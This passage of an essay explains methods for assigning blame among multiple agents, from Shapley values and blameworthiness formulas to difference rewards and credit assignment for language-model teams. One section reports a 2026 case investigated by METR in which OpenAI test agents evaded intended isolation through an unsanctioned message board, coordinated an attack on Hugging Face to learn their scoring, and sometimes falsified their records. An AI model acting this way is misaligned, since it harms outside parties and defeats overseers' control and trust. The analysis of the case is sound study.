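The argument relies only on symmetry (equal blame at first), invariance (no blame for a medic who can't help) and efficiency (all of the shortfall assigned), so no method can satisfy those three properties and performance monotonicity as well.

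Average participation gives up some efficiency to get closer to the right incentive. Call an agent pivotal if it adds something to at least one group. For every group, the method splits Δ(S) equally among the pivotal agents in it, and then averages over all 2ⁿ − 1 groups that aren't empty. A pivotal agent's blame is therefore

βᵢ = [1 / (2ⁿ − 1)] · Σ Δ(S) / (number of pivotal agents in S),

where the sum runs over the groups that include i. An agent that isn't pivotal gets 0.

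In the medics' case, this gives the first medic a blame of 1 at the start and about 0.73 after the partial treatment, so its blame falls, as it should. However, about 0.37 of the 1.1 shortfall is then assigned to nobody. The incentive can also fail, because the method guarantees performance monotonicity only if the change in policy leaves the same agents pivotal, and here the second medic stops being pivotal. If the partial treatment had been worth 0.1 instead of 0.9, the first medic's blame would have risen to about 1.27.

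The amount left unassigned can be large. In the running example, A and B get 3/7 each, which leaves only 1/7 unassigned. With three blows of 100 points, each attacker gets 1/21, so 6/7 of the responsibility for the death goes unassigned, even though all three attackers took part. Average participation is least informative when agents had to act together to prevent the harm. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff and say that no single method is best.

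### Testing the methods in simulation

Their first experiment tests for the perverse incentive. Two agents control one character on an 8-by-8 grid. The first, a driver, chooses where to move. The second, a supervisor, can replace the driver's move with the one the best single-agent policy would choose, for a penalty of 0.05. The penalty for entering a square is 0.01 for most squares, 0.02 for some, and 0.5 for the dangerous ones. Reaching the goal is worth 1.

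The driver follows the best policy 40% of the time and otherwise follows its own, which partly ignores the danger. The supervisor knows the driver's habits but may be wrong about how often the driver follows the best policy. For each belief tested, the supervisor was trained to act as well as it could given that belief. Since the supervisor performs best when its belief is correct, a method of assigning blame that creates good incentives should blame it least when it believes the figure is 40%.

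Under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index (which are identical for two agents), a supervisor that wanted to minimise its blame would have done better with a false belief about its partner. This was not the case under marginal contribution, average participation or, in this experiment, max-efficient rationality. The medics' game was built to produce this fault, but the grid looks like an ordinary task, so the fault is harder to dismiss as a product of contrived examples.

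The second experiment is about coordination. Four agents move along a graph for five steps, and at each step every agent chooses the upper or the lower level. The team gets +1 for a step if enough agents choose the lower level and −1 if not, except at the last step, which is always worth 0. All four agents always choose the upper level, so they always fail. The researchers varied m, the minimum number of agents that must choose the lower level for the team to get +1, from one to four.

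When m = 1, any agent could have fixed the problem alone, so marginal contribution assigns the full shortfall to each agent, and the amounts add up to far more than the shortfall. When m = 2, no agent could have fixed it alone, and marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality both assign nothing, while the Banzhaf index assigns too much. The middle column of the table of strikes shows the same pattern for the same reason. The Shapley value assigns exactly the shortfall at every level of m. Average participation never assigns too much, but it assigns much less as m rises.

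### When the judge isn't sure what the agents do

So far the judge has known every agent's policy, but usually the judge has to estimate the policies from behaviour. The obvious approach is to calculate the Shapley value as if the best estimate were correct. Triantafyllou and colleagues compare this with two more cautious approaches, both of which start from the full range of policies the judge considers plausible.

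One approach uses the plausible joint policy under which the team performs best. The estimated shortfall is then no larger than the real one, so the total blame can't be too high, although an individual agent may still get more than it should. The other approach calculates each agent's blame under the plausible policy most favourable to that agent. This satisfies Blackstone consistency, which requires that no agent be blamed more than it should be. The experiments used a simpler calculation that can only err further towards leniency.

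The experiments used the grid and a version of the graph in which the team succeeds when two agents are on each level. Errors of varying size were added to the policy estimates, and the experiments were repeated with ten random seeds. The best-estimate approach typically assigned an agent too much blame, increasingly so as the errors grew. The Blackstone approach never did, but the total blame it assigned shrank as uncertainty increased.

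Next they made all five methods Blackstone-consistent and measured how much the blame each assigned differed from what it would assign with full knowledge. Average participation differed least. The Shapley value differed more but assigned more blame in total. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when errors were fairly small.

A method that assigns little blame to begin with has less of it to lose under uncertainty, so this result doesn't show that average participation is the better method. A rule that always assigned zero would be perfectly robust. The researchers make the same point and conclude that methods that assign more of the blame are often less robust to uncertainty. Leniency also gives agents less reason to behave well, because they expect reduced penalties. A simulator's owner can often avoid this uncertainty by reading the agents' policies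 directly from the code, though this won't work for language models.

None of the five methods accounts for whether anyone broke a rule. Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrate this with a crash at a junction. One driver runs a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash by acting differently. The other is driving legally but would probably have avoided it by speeding. A method based on who could have prevented the crash blames the second driver more. Most people would blame the first, and the researchers present their approach as a complement to rule-based judgements, not a replacement.

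### Too many groups to check

Three agents can form eight groups, counting the empty one; 20 can form about a million, and 50 about a quadrillion. Analyzing a single episode may require a separate replay for each group. Analyzing policies takes more computation, because calculating Δ(S) requires finding the best joint policy for everyone in S. On a laptop, Triantafyllou and colleagues needed about 2 seconds to calculate the Shapley value for the four agents on the graph, and about 92 seconds for the Blackstone-consistent version.

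Computing the Chockler-Halpern degree doesn't require checking every group, but finding the smallest number of changes that would make an action critical is also hard. Chockler and Halpern show that a few questions of the form "could k or fewer changes make this action critical?" are enough to find that number, since each answer can halve the range of possible values. But each question requires a search through combinations of changes, and nobody knows a fast way to do that in general.

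The usual way to approximate the Shapley value is to sample orders at random instead of trying them all. In each sampled order, the agents refrain one at a time until the victim is saved, and responsibility is assigned to the agent whose refraining saved the victim. An agent's estimated share is the fraction of sampled orders in which it is assigned responsibility. With 1,000 orders, the standard error of a share is at most 0.016, however many agents there are. The estimated shares still add up to exactly 1, because each order assigns responsibility to exactly one agent.

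We can also avoid replaying the episode after every agent in the order. If having one more agent refrain never puts the victim back in danger, we can test the midpoint of the order, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the point where the victim becomes safe, and so on. For 50 agents, that takes about six replays per order, or 6,000 for 1,000 orders. This shortcut can fail when agents react to one another, because removing one attacker may provoke another, and 1,000 orders may then need as many as 50,000 replays. Sampling also tends to miss agents who matter only rarely, so with 1,000 orders an agent with a true share of 1 in 5,000 will probably get zero.

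Sometimes the structure of the problem makes sampling unnecessary. Fifty identical attackers must get 1/50 each by symmetry. If there are two squads of 25 identical attackers, only the number who refrain in each squad matters, so there are 676 cases to check instead of a quadrillion. When a death depends only on total damage, as in the running example, a program can count how many groups of each size account for each amount of damage without listing the groups.

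Ignoring large groups is a riskier shortcut. The card-game searches for actual causes considered at most four changed actions. If ten agents each strike for 100 points and the victim would have survived only if all ten had held back, a search with that limit would find no one responsible for the death.

Sampling reduces the number of groups but not the computation needed to find the best policy for each. Triantafyllou and colleagues list scaling to more agents and richer environments among the most important steps for making their methods more widely useful, and suggest borrowing from multi-agent reinforcement learning.

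### Should the shares add up?

The choice between these methods depends largely on whether the agents' shares should add up to the whole harm. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, take it as an axiom that they should, which they see as part of what it means to divide something. They first work out how blameworthy a group is and then divide that among its members. Together with symmetry and a monotonicity condition, the axiom also leads them to the Shapley value.

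Making the shares add up to the total harm is also practical. If the shares in each episode add up to one death, a designer can sum them over 1,000 episodes to find how many deaths each type of agent was responsible for, and the totals will match the number of deaths. With marginal contribution, the running example would count as two deaths and the version with three lethal blows as none. Compensation should also add up to the total harm, since a victim who loses 100 points should not receive 200. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Ferey and Dehez on legal cases in which the damage done by one party depends on what earlier parties did. Ferey and Dehez found that dividing the damages according to the Shapley value gave reasonable results that fitted well with some existing case law.

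However, it may not be possible to divide responsibility for some harms into shares. Friedenberg and Halpern describe an argument from the philosopher David Cooper, who compared a group's conduct to a stew. The stew is delicious because of how the flavours combine, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the deliciousness is due to the carrots. A group might likewise be responsible for something without each member having a definite share. A panic that spreads through a crowd of simulated agents might be such a case, but three lethal blows don't seem to be, since we can describe exactly what each attacker did and would have done alone.

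A more worrying objection is that shares that add up to a fixed total get smaller as more agents join in. Suppose ten attackers each strike for 10 points, and all ten strikes are needed to kill the victim. Each attacker could have prevented the death by holding back, so each has a marginal contribution of 1 and a Chockler-Halpern degree of 1. The Shapley value gives each of them a tenth. That may be the right way to divide compensation among them, but it would be odd to call an attacker only 10% responsible for a death it could have prevented on its own.

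The law sometimes makes each wrongdoer liable for the full damage, an arrangement called joint and several liability. Friedenberg and Halpern think it more reasonable to suppose that the law has aims here besides measuring blame than to conclude that responsibility needn't add up. If one wrongdoer has no money or can't be found, the victim can still recover everything from another. That defendant can then try to get some of it back from the rest, which requires deciding how much each should bear.

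Agents' shares of responsibility should add up to the total when there is a fixed quantity to divide, such as a payment, a pool of reward or a count of deaths. They needn't add up when the question is how seriously to take each agent's conduct. Forcing them to do so in that case lets each agent reduce its responsibility just by acting alongside others. Even when shares do add up, the total should include only the harm that the agents could have prevented, as in Mu and Najib's example of two cars in the snow.

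With only a few agents, an investigator can list the groups that could have prevented the harm instead of committing to one way of dividing responsibility. The running example has eight possible groups, six of which could have saved the victim. Readers who know which six can calculate the marginal contributions, the Shapley and Banzhaf shares, and average participation themselves. They couldn't do this from the final percentages alone. For example, "A 50%, B 50%" could describe two attackers who could each have prevented the death, or two who could have prevented it only together.

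## When does a cause, or a whole team, deserve blame?

Suppose A wanted the victim dead, while B mistook the victim for a training dummy. The event record and the result of every replay would be the same as if both had meant to kill. Each strike is still a but-for cause of the death, and the Shapley value still gives each agent half. But most people would blame A far more than B. To explain why, we need to know what each agent believed when it acted and what it would have given up by acting differently.

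### What the agent believed, and what restraint would have cost

Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, a paper with Max Kleiman-Weiner, puts beliefs and costs into one formula. Suppose an agent chose action a when it could have chosen a′, and let φ be a bad outcome. The agent's beliefs before acting give each action some probability of leading to φ, and the first ingredient is the difference:

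δ = max{0, P(φ if a) − P(φ if a′)}.

Let c(a) and c(a′) be the expected costs of the two actions, which may include effort, danger and emotional strain. The degree of blameworthiness of a for φ, compared with a′, is

δ · [N − max{c(a′) − c(a), 0}] / N.

N must be greater than the cost of any available action, and a larger N makes cost less of an excuse for the agent. An investigator calculates the result for every alternative and takes the highest.

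In one version of the running example, a commander, D, orders B to strike. B believes that striking will raise the victim's risk of death from 0.1 to 0.7, so δ is 0.6. B loses nothing by striking, but D will punish disobedience by taking 40 of B's health points.

| N | B's blameworthiness for the death |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 × 10/50 = 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.6 × 60/100 = 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 × 960/1,000 = 0.576 |

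If D has the same beliefs and could have withheld the order at no cost, D's blameworthiness is 0.6 for any N. The threat therefore partly excuses B but does not excuse D.

Now suppose B could also have struck with the flat of its sword, which B believes would have left a risk of 0.3 and brought only 5 points of punishment. With N at 100, comparing the real strike with this one gives 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. That is higher than 0.36, so having this milder option raises B's blameworthiness to 0.38.

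The table also shows how much blameworthiness depends on N. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to vary with the situation and accept that the choice is somewhat subjective. The measure clearly has to give some weight to cost. In their example, Bob could have saved Tom, so δ is 1, but only by giving up his own life, and we don't usually blame him for staying alive. Anyone who reports a degree of blameworthiness should also report N, and preferably the results for several values of N.

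Blameworthiness is also specific to an outcome. In another of their examples, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it can't save five of them, but it cuts the sixth person's risk of death to 0.2. Someone who doesn't pull it is not blameworthy for the five deaths, but δ for the sixth death is 0.8.

Because B believed the victim was a dummy, δ is zero, and so is B's blameworthiness. This may be too generous if the victim was shouting for help. Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of a drunk driver who sincerely believes it is safe to drive. We still blame the driver because we don't accept the belief as an excuse. The formula works with any set of beliefs, so an investigator can use the beliefs the agent should have had, but must then defend that choice.

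### What the agent intended

An agent can be blameworthy for a death it didn't want, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test for intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. To work out what the agent would have done, they assume it always chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

The trolley problem shows how the test works. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. An agent can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. If pulling the lever made no difference to whether the man died, the agent would still pull it to save the five. The agent therefore doesn't intend his death.

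In a variant called *loop*, the side track rejoins the main track before the five people, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. If pulling the lever couldn't cause that collision, it wouldn't save anyone, and the agent would have no reason to pull it. The agent therefore intends the trolley to hit him. Whether the agent also intends him to *die* depends on whether the model separates being hit from dying. Pulling the lever raises the man's risk of death from 0 to 1 in both versions, so δ is the same, but people typically find pulling it less acceptable in the loop.

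The same test distinguishes two motives A might have had for its strike. Suppose A wants the victim's food. If A can take food only from a corpse, it would not have struck unless the strike could help kill the victim, so it intended the death. If A struck to drive the victim away from the food, it would have struck even if the strike could not help kill the victim, so the death was a side effect.

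An investigator might run this test directly by making the victim unkillable and checking whether A still strikes. This works if A plans its actions and knows about the change. It can mislead if A follows a policy learned in a world where strikes kill, because the policy may produce the same strike even when A no longer gains anything from it. Retraining A in the changed world would be a better test, but it would show what a retrained agent learns to do, which is only indirect evidence of what the original agent was aiming at.

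### When no member could have changed the outcome alone

B also escapes blame if it believes that another soldier would otherwise strike with the same effect, because δ is then zero. If every soldier correctly believes this, the formula assigns no blame to any of them for a killing they carried out together.

Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate the same problem with 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that ten others will overfish, so each overfishes too, and the fish die. Each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to zero. We can't call their beliefs unreasonable either, since they predicted correctly.

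The solution is to compare what the group did with what it could have organised. Let P₁ be the probability of the bad outcome as things stood and P₂ the probability after some collective effort, such as lobbying for a legal limit on catches. Let c₁ and c₂ be the group's total expected costs in each case, including the cost of organising. The group's blameworthiness relative to that effort is

max{0, P₁ − P₂} · [N − max{c₂ − c₁, 0}] / N,

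and its overall blameworthiness is the highest value over all the efforts it could feasibly have made. It doesn't matter whether the members would have wanted to make the effort. If no two fishermen speak the same language, organising costs so much that the group's blameworthiness is close to zero. If they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished, it is high. The Shapley value then divides the total among the members.

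Suppose A, B and C each strike for 100 points at the same moment, and each expected the other two to strike. None is blameworthy alone. If they could have called off the attack at a total cost of 10, and N is 100, the group's blameworthiness is 0.9, or 0.3 each.

Friedenberg and Halpern's main example is a seven-member committee voting on a bill that everyone thinks should pass. The bill needs four votes, but five members vote no, perhaps to please their constituents, and it fails. The first member believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that if n members applied social pressure, at a cost of 100 each, everyone's chance of voting yes would rise by 5n percentage points. Switching her own vote would have cost her another 2,000.

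Given her beliefs, the bill had a 0.544 chance of passing without any pressure. If all seven applied pressure, each of the others would vote yes with probability 0.95, and the bill would pass with probability 0.998 even without her vote. The pressure would therefore raise the chance of passing by 0.453, at a cost of 700. Friedenberg and Halpern don't state N, but their results fit N = 5,000, which gives 0.453 × 4,300/5,000 = 0.390 for the group. The next table shows how the figures change with the beliefs, costs and vote of the member being judged.

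| Change from the first member's case | Group | Member |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Switching her vote costs 500 instead of 2,000 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure adds 3 points per person instead of 5 | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| The others start with a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

If switching her vote is easier, the member is more blameworthy, but the group's degree of blame stays the same because its best plan was for everyone to apply pressure while she kept voting no. Even a member who voted yes gets some blame, since she could have pressured the others.

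All this assumes that the members could have influenced one another. If they instead vote by secret ballot with no chance to talk, the only way left to help the bill is for the first member to switch her own vote, which raises its chance of passing from 0.544 to 0.821 at a cost of 2,000. With N at 5,000, the group's blameworthiness falls by more than half, to 0.166. The first member's own blameworthiness rises from 0.073 to 0.166, because all of the group's blame now belongs to her.

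This odd result comes partly from the set-up, in which only the member being judged can decide to switch her vote, while the others vote by chance and respond to pressure. Each member's figure therefore comes from a different model, so adding the figures together would be a mistake.

Investigators can check whether coordination was possible more easily in a simulation than on a real committee. They can find out whether the agents had a channel for messages, knew about it, and had time to use it before the harm occurred. Without this check, a figure for group blame is mostly a guess about how hard it would have been for the agents to organise.

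### Bringing about an outcome and being able to prevent it

Beliefs and costs are often missing from the record. Karimian and colleagues do without them and ask which agents contributed to an outcome and which had a choice about it. They define four kinds of responsibility for a group, which may have only one member:

- *Causal* responsibility means that every member made a move in the same minimal chain of moves that was enough for the outcome.
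- *Active* responsibility means that the group's strategy guaranteed the outcome whatever anyone else did, that no smaller group could have guaranteed it, and that the outcome was avoidable.
- *Passive* responsibility means that the outcome happened, but the group had another strategy that would have prevented it, given the strategies everyone else was following.
- *Combined* responsibility means that the group was both causally and passively responsible.

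In one example of attempted murder, two killers each put half a lethal dose in a drink, and a waiter serves it. If the waiter hadn't served it, the second killer would have done so a moment later. A guard could have stepped in but did nothing.

| Group | Causal | Passive | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both killers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waiter | Yes | No | No |
| Guard | No | Yes | No |

The killers aren't actively responsible, because the guard could have stopped them. The guard isn't causally responsible, because on this account doing nothing is never an actual cause.

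Karimian and colleagues describe the waiter as an innocent bystander, but the waiter lacks combined responsibility because the second killer was ready to serve the drink, not because the waiter was innocent. Without that backup, the waiter could have prevented the attempt by not serving, and would have combined responsibility despite knowing nothing about the poison. A waiter who knew about the poison and served it anyway would still be cleared if the backup was in place. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula handles both cases better. A waiter who has no reason to suspect poison has a blameworthiness of zero, and one who knows about the poison but not about the backup has a blameworthiness of 1 if refusing costs nothing.

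*Orders* raise a different problem. If D orders B to strike, and B would otherwise have held back, D is passively responsible for the resulting death. But a causal chain includes an earlier move only if it made a later one possible or effective. B was physically able to strike without the order, so the order is not part of the chain and D has no combined responsibility. If the simulation's rules allow a soldier to strike only when ordered, the order becomes part of the chain. Whether a commander answers for a killing shouldn't depend on which moves the designer made legal, so for chains of command it is safer to report causal and passive responsibility separately.

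In a vote, many agents can be causally responsible for a result that none of them could have changed alone. Suppose ten agents vote on removing another from their society, as agents do in Emergence World. Six votes are enough, and seven agents vote in favour. Each of the seven belongs to some set of six that would have been enough, so each is causally responsible. None is passively responsible alone, because the other six votes would still have been enough. Any two of them together are both causally and passively responsible. A voter who thought there was a 20% chance of casting the deciding vote would have a blameworthiness of 0.2 if voting the other way had no downside, even though their vote didn't change the result.

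Blame is harder to assign to *bystanders*. Suppose ten agents watch a victim bleed to death, and any one of them could have saved it without any sacrifice. Each is passively but not causally responsible. Suppose also that each believed the other nine would each help independently with probability 0.2. An agent that did nothing then expected the victim to die with probability 0.8⁹, or about 0.13, so its blameworthiness is about 0.13. If it had been the only witness, its blameworthiness would have been 1.

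The group formula doesn't fix this, because a group's blameworthiness can't exceed the probability of the bad outcome under the beliefs we use, and that is still 0.13. It worked for the fishermen because they expected a disaster, whereas these bystanders expect a rescue. We would have to judge the bystanders by the beliefs they should have had. After several seconds with nobody moving, a reasonable bystander would stop expecting the others to help.

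Karimian and colleagues leave the bystander effect open, along with knowledge, intention and how to divide a group's responsibility among its members. They suggest obligations might help. If a child gets muddy, for instance, a daycare worker should bear more responsibility than the other people who saw it happen. A simulator could store such duties in each agent's role, like the baseline that requires a medic to treat the wounded.

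### Risks that came to nothing

If A shoots at the victim and misses, there is no harm to assign. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula still gives A a degree of blameworthiness, because it uses only what A believed beforehand. Most definitions of responsibility in multi-agent systems, including the causal and passive kinds above, apply only if the outcome happened.

Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, argue that this requirement is often too strong. They point to offences such as reckless driving or leaving a gun where a child can reach it, for which someone can be at fault even if nobody gets hurt. In one of their examples, a self-driving car on a motorway has an accident risk of 0.001%. It can keep its speed, accelerate and raise the risk to 0.005%, or pull into a car park and reduce it to zero. Under the usual definition, a car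 that keeps its speed and crashes is responsible because it could have stopped, while a car that accelerates and doesn't crash is not responsible.

They also describe a medical adviser whose patient has a 60% chance of dying untreated. Three treatments would reduce that risk to 55%, 30% and 10%. Suppose the adviser picks the least effective one and the patient dies. Under the usual definition, the adviser isn't responsible, because no treatment was certain to prevent the death.

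Gladyshev and colleagues consider three alternatives. An agent might be responsible for letting a risk exceed a fixed threshold, for not choosing the safest option, or for raising the risk above its starting level. The table applies them to both examples, with thresholds of 20% for the patient and 0.001% for the car.

| Choice | Risk | Exceeds threshold | Not the safest | Raises the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
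| Treatment A | 55% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Treatment B | 30% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Treatment C | 10% | No | No | No |
| Keep speed | 0.001% | No | Yes | No |
| Accelerate | 0.005% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop | 0% | No | No | No |

Requiring the safest option makes sense for the adviser, but under that rule every car that stays on the road would be at fault. Blaming only agents who raise the risk makes sense for the car, but it would let the adviser prescribe a nearly useless treatment. Risk thresholds can work for both, but someone has to set them, and the law on endangerment usually doesn't specify a number. Gladyshev and colleagues accept that different settings need different definitions, and they regard the logic they built for stating those definitions as their main contribution.

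Measuring blameworthiness by degree avoids some of these problems. If costs are equal, prescribing Treatment A when C was available scores 0.45, while accelerating instead of stopping scores 0.00005. Including the cost of abandoning a journey would lower the car's score further. However, a very small risk repeated over millions of journeys can still lead to many deaths, so a low score for one decision does not justify ignoring the policy behind it.

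All three definitions also require that the agents knew *which* action would reduce the risk. Gladyshev and colleagues illustrate this with a safe. You may know that some password opens it without knowing which one. By the same reasoning, a medic with ten unlabelled bottles is not responsible for failing to pick the one that contains the antidote.

To use any of these definitions, an investigator needs a record of attempts. A log that contains only changes in health would have no entry for A's missed shot.

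### How people judge a human and an AI

Formal definitions may not match how people assign responsibility. Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg (2024), in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, tested this with a simulated commute. A human, Jane, and an AI share a car on an 8-by-8 grid and must reach Jane's workplace before time runs out. Jane knows which roads are closed, while the AI has data on which of several traffic spots are congested. Each congested spot delays the car by ten time steps. Neither can detect an accident until the car is next to it. At some point the AI asks Jane whether to switch drivers, or asks her to confirm that it should keep driving, and she decides who drives the rest of the way.

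Fifty people recruited online watched 16 failed commutes and rated Jane's and the AI's responsibility from 0 to 100. The commutes came in eight pairs. Within a pair, the car took the same path and Jane made the same decision, but the traffic differed somewhere the car never went. As a result, the opposite decision would have got Jane to work on time in one version but not in the other. The researchers mirrored one grid in each pair so that participants wouldn't recognise it.

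Their model predicts Jane's responsibility from two quantities:

r = α₁ + α₂E + α₃S + α₄ES.

E is how likely Jane was to make the opposite decision, given what she believed. S is the probability that the opposite decision would have led to success, which the researchers estimated by simulating the rest of the journey 300 times. They fitted the α coefficients to the ratings. For the AI, the model uses the chance of success if the AI had never driven, plus any responsibility not assigned to Jane.

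On average, participants rated Jane 6.5 points more responsible when the opposite decision would have succeeded. The 95% interval ran from −0.75 to 13.8, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of zero. Participants also held her more responsible when her decision was wrong given what she knew, as a theory based on beliefs predicts. On average, they rated the AI less responsible than Jane, and its average rating was the same whether her decision was right or wrong.

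The model's predictions for Jane had a correlation of 0.83 with the average ratings, compared with 0.38 for a simple rule based on how long she drove. For the AI, the simple rule did better, at 0.96 against 0.64, though ratings of the AI didn't vary much. Individuals also differed widely. The driving-time rule best described 21 of the 50 participants, while the full model best described only three.

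These numbers are small, and being late for work is very different from killing someone. Still, many participants seem to have judged each driver by how much they did, which resembles dividing credit for a kill by damage dealt. If a system assigns responsibility by counterfactuals alone, some users will probably find the results strange.

### Counting who took part

In a real case from July 2026 with hundreds of participants, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of how the agents worked together.

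OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found and used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. That is 58% of the agents on the board, but if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, it is 3.5% of the total. The total is the better starting point for estimating how often such agents would join an attack. However, the agents didn't all face the same situation, and those that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that were, by mistake, impossible to complete.

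The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This let them distinguish several roles:

- One agent founded the main board, and its first message asked for help with an impossible task.
- Another arrived about ten hours later and became a coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, around 10% of all those on the board while it was active.
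- Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 agents sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator.
- Some agents took part in experiments that risked failing their own task, in order to get information for the group.

Counting 700 agents treats them all alike. The founder asked for help days before the attack, so how much we can blame it for the attack depends on what it could have foreseen at the time. The coordinator contributed far more than most, but many agents were already working on the same projects when it arrived, so we can't assume the attack would have failed without it. According to METR's evidence, agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test scored them, which suggests that any harm to Hugging Face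 was a side effect they accepted.

The listed roles are less certain than they look. METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and its data was missing a small part of the activity. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record on a small scale.

The case also shows why investigators need to check whether agents can coordinate. OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated, but hundreds of them divided up work and developed signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. An investigator who relied on the intended design would have wrongly concluded that the agents couldn't organise, and so that the group had no blame beyond that of its members. If the attack needed only some of the 700 agents, no single agent could have prevented it just by leaving. But the agents had a working way to stop together, so the group can't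 be excused by saying that coordination was too hard.

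## How do causal records become rewards, and how can agents exploit them?

So far we have used records and replays to judge agents after the harm was done. Reinforcement learning can turn the same information into rewards that change what agents do next. The reward can come from the team's result, the event record, or a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

The table applies one reward of each kind to the running example, assuming the designer wants victims to live. The team reward gives every agent −1 for the death. The event-based reward gives the instigator −0.5 for each point of health removed. The difference reward is the team's score minus what the team would have scored without the agent's action.

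| Agent | Team reward | Event-based reward | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | −1 | −15 | 0 |
| A | −1 | −30 | −1 |
| B | −1 | −5 | −1 |

The team reward penalizes C for a death it could not have prevented. The event-based reward gives C three times B's penalty, although only B's strike was a but-for cause of the death. Designers still like event-based rewards because they arrive when the blow lands and need no replay.

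### Where the difference reward comes from

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the difference reward while looking for private rewards that would lead self-interested learners to a good joint result. Let G(z) be the team's score when the agents make the joint move z. Write zᵢ for agent i's part of that move and z₋ᵢ for everyone else's. Now consider any reward of the form

gᵢ(z) = G(z) − D(z₋ᵢ),

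where D can be any function of the other agents' moves. If agent i changes its move and the others don't, D stays the same, so the agent's reward changes by exactly as much as the team's score. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* calls such rewards *factored*.

The plain team reward is also factored, with D = 0, but it is hard to learn from in a large group. Suppose the fight in the running example is one of 100 in a simulated war, and each of the other 99 ends in a death half the time. The number of deaths in those 99 fights has a standard deviation of about 5, while A's decision changes the total by 1. To estimate A's effect with a standard error of half a death, we would need about 200 episodes in which A strikes and 200 in which it doesn't.

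A good choice of D cancels this noise. In the *wonderful life utility*, which *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* presents as both factored and easy to learn from, D is the score the team would have had if agent i had made a fixed default move dᵢ:

gᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, dᵢ).

The deaths in the other 99 fights appear in both terms and cancel out. With waiting as the default, A gets −1 − 0 = −1, B gets the same, and C gets −1 − (−1) = 0.

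The default is a baseline, but the choice of default matters less here than the choice of baseline did in judging the medic who walked past. For any given moves by the other agents, changing the default shifts the agent's reward by the same amount whatever the agent does, so its best move stays the same.

If all three agents strike for 100 points, each gets a difference reward of 0, and each would also get 0 for holding back. The team reward is no better, since each agent gets −1 whether or not it strikes. An attacker can learn only from episodes in which the other two hold back. If each holds back 10% of the time, this happens in one episode in a hundred. In the original example, A's strike matters whenever B strikes, which at the same rate would be 90% of episodes.

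Rewards based on the Shapley value avoid this problem. An attacker would get −1/3 for striking alongside the other two and 0 for holding back, so it would have a reason to hold back even if the victim will die anyway. But these rewards aren't factored, so they can punish an agent for improving the team's result, as happened to the medic who gave a partial treatment.

### COMA's baseline

To calculate a difference reward, we need the score of an episode that never happened. A designer who can't replay the episode has to estimate that score. Foerster and colleagues did this in 2018 with counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA. During training, a critic learns to estimate the expected return Q(s, a) when the agents take joint action a in state s. Agent i's learning signal is

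Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over every action a′ᵢ that the agent could have taken, and πᵢ(a′ᵢ) is the probability that its policy would have chosen that action. The baseline is therefore the agent's average result, with the other agents' current actions held fixed. Wolpert and Tumer had already proposed the same comparison without a learned critic. They called it the *aristocrat utility*, which *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* explains as a loose reference to comparing an agent's action with the average one.

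Suppose A strikes 90% of the time in this situation and B is about to strike. A's baseline is −0.9, so A gets −0.1 for striking and +0.9 for holding back. If A strikes only 10% of the time, the baseline is −0.1, so A gets −0.9 for striking and +0.1 for holding back. The gap between the two actions is 1 in both cases, which is enough for training. But the numbers would be absurd as verdicts, because a habitual killer would get a ninth of the penalty that an occasional killer gets for the same killing.

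COMA's critic has to cover every combination of actions, and *COSAC* points out that the number of combinations grows exponentially with team size. Ten agents with ten actions each have 10 billion possible combinations. COMA also needs a list of the actions each agent could have taken. That is easy if the options are to strike, wait or retreat, but nobody can list every message a language model might have written.

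### Credit in teams of language models

Researchers working on language-model teams can sample alternative messages instead of listing them all. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called C3. The method goes back to one message in a recorded run and has the same agent write several alternatives from the same context. It then replaces the original with each alternative and lets the later agents finish the task, usually several times. A message's credit is the average score that follows it minus the average score that follows the other alternatives.

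Unlike the replays that identify actual causes, C3's replays draw new random events each time instead of keeping the old ones. Its credit therefore measures how much a message helps on average, not whether it caused a particular success or failure. The method also requires the record to contain everything that affects what happens next. Chen and colleagues say their guarantee no longer holds if, for example, an agent has changed a file that nobody logged.

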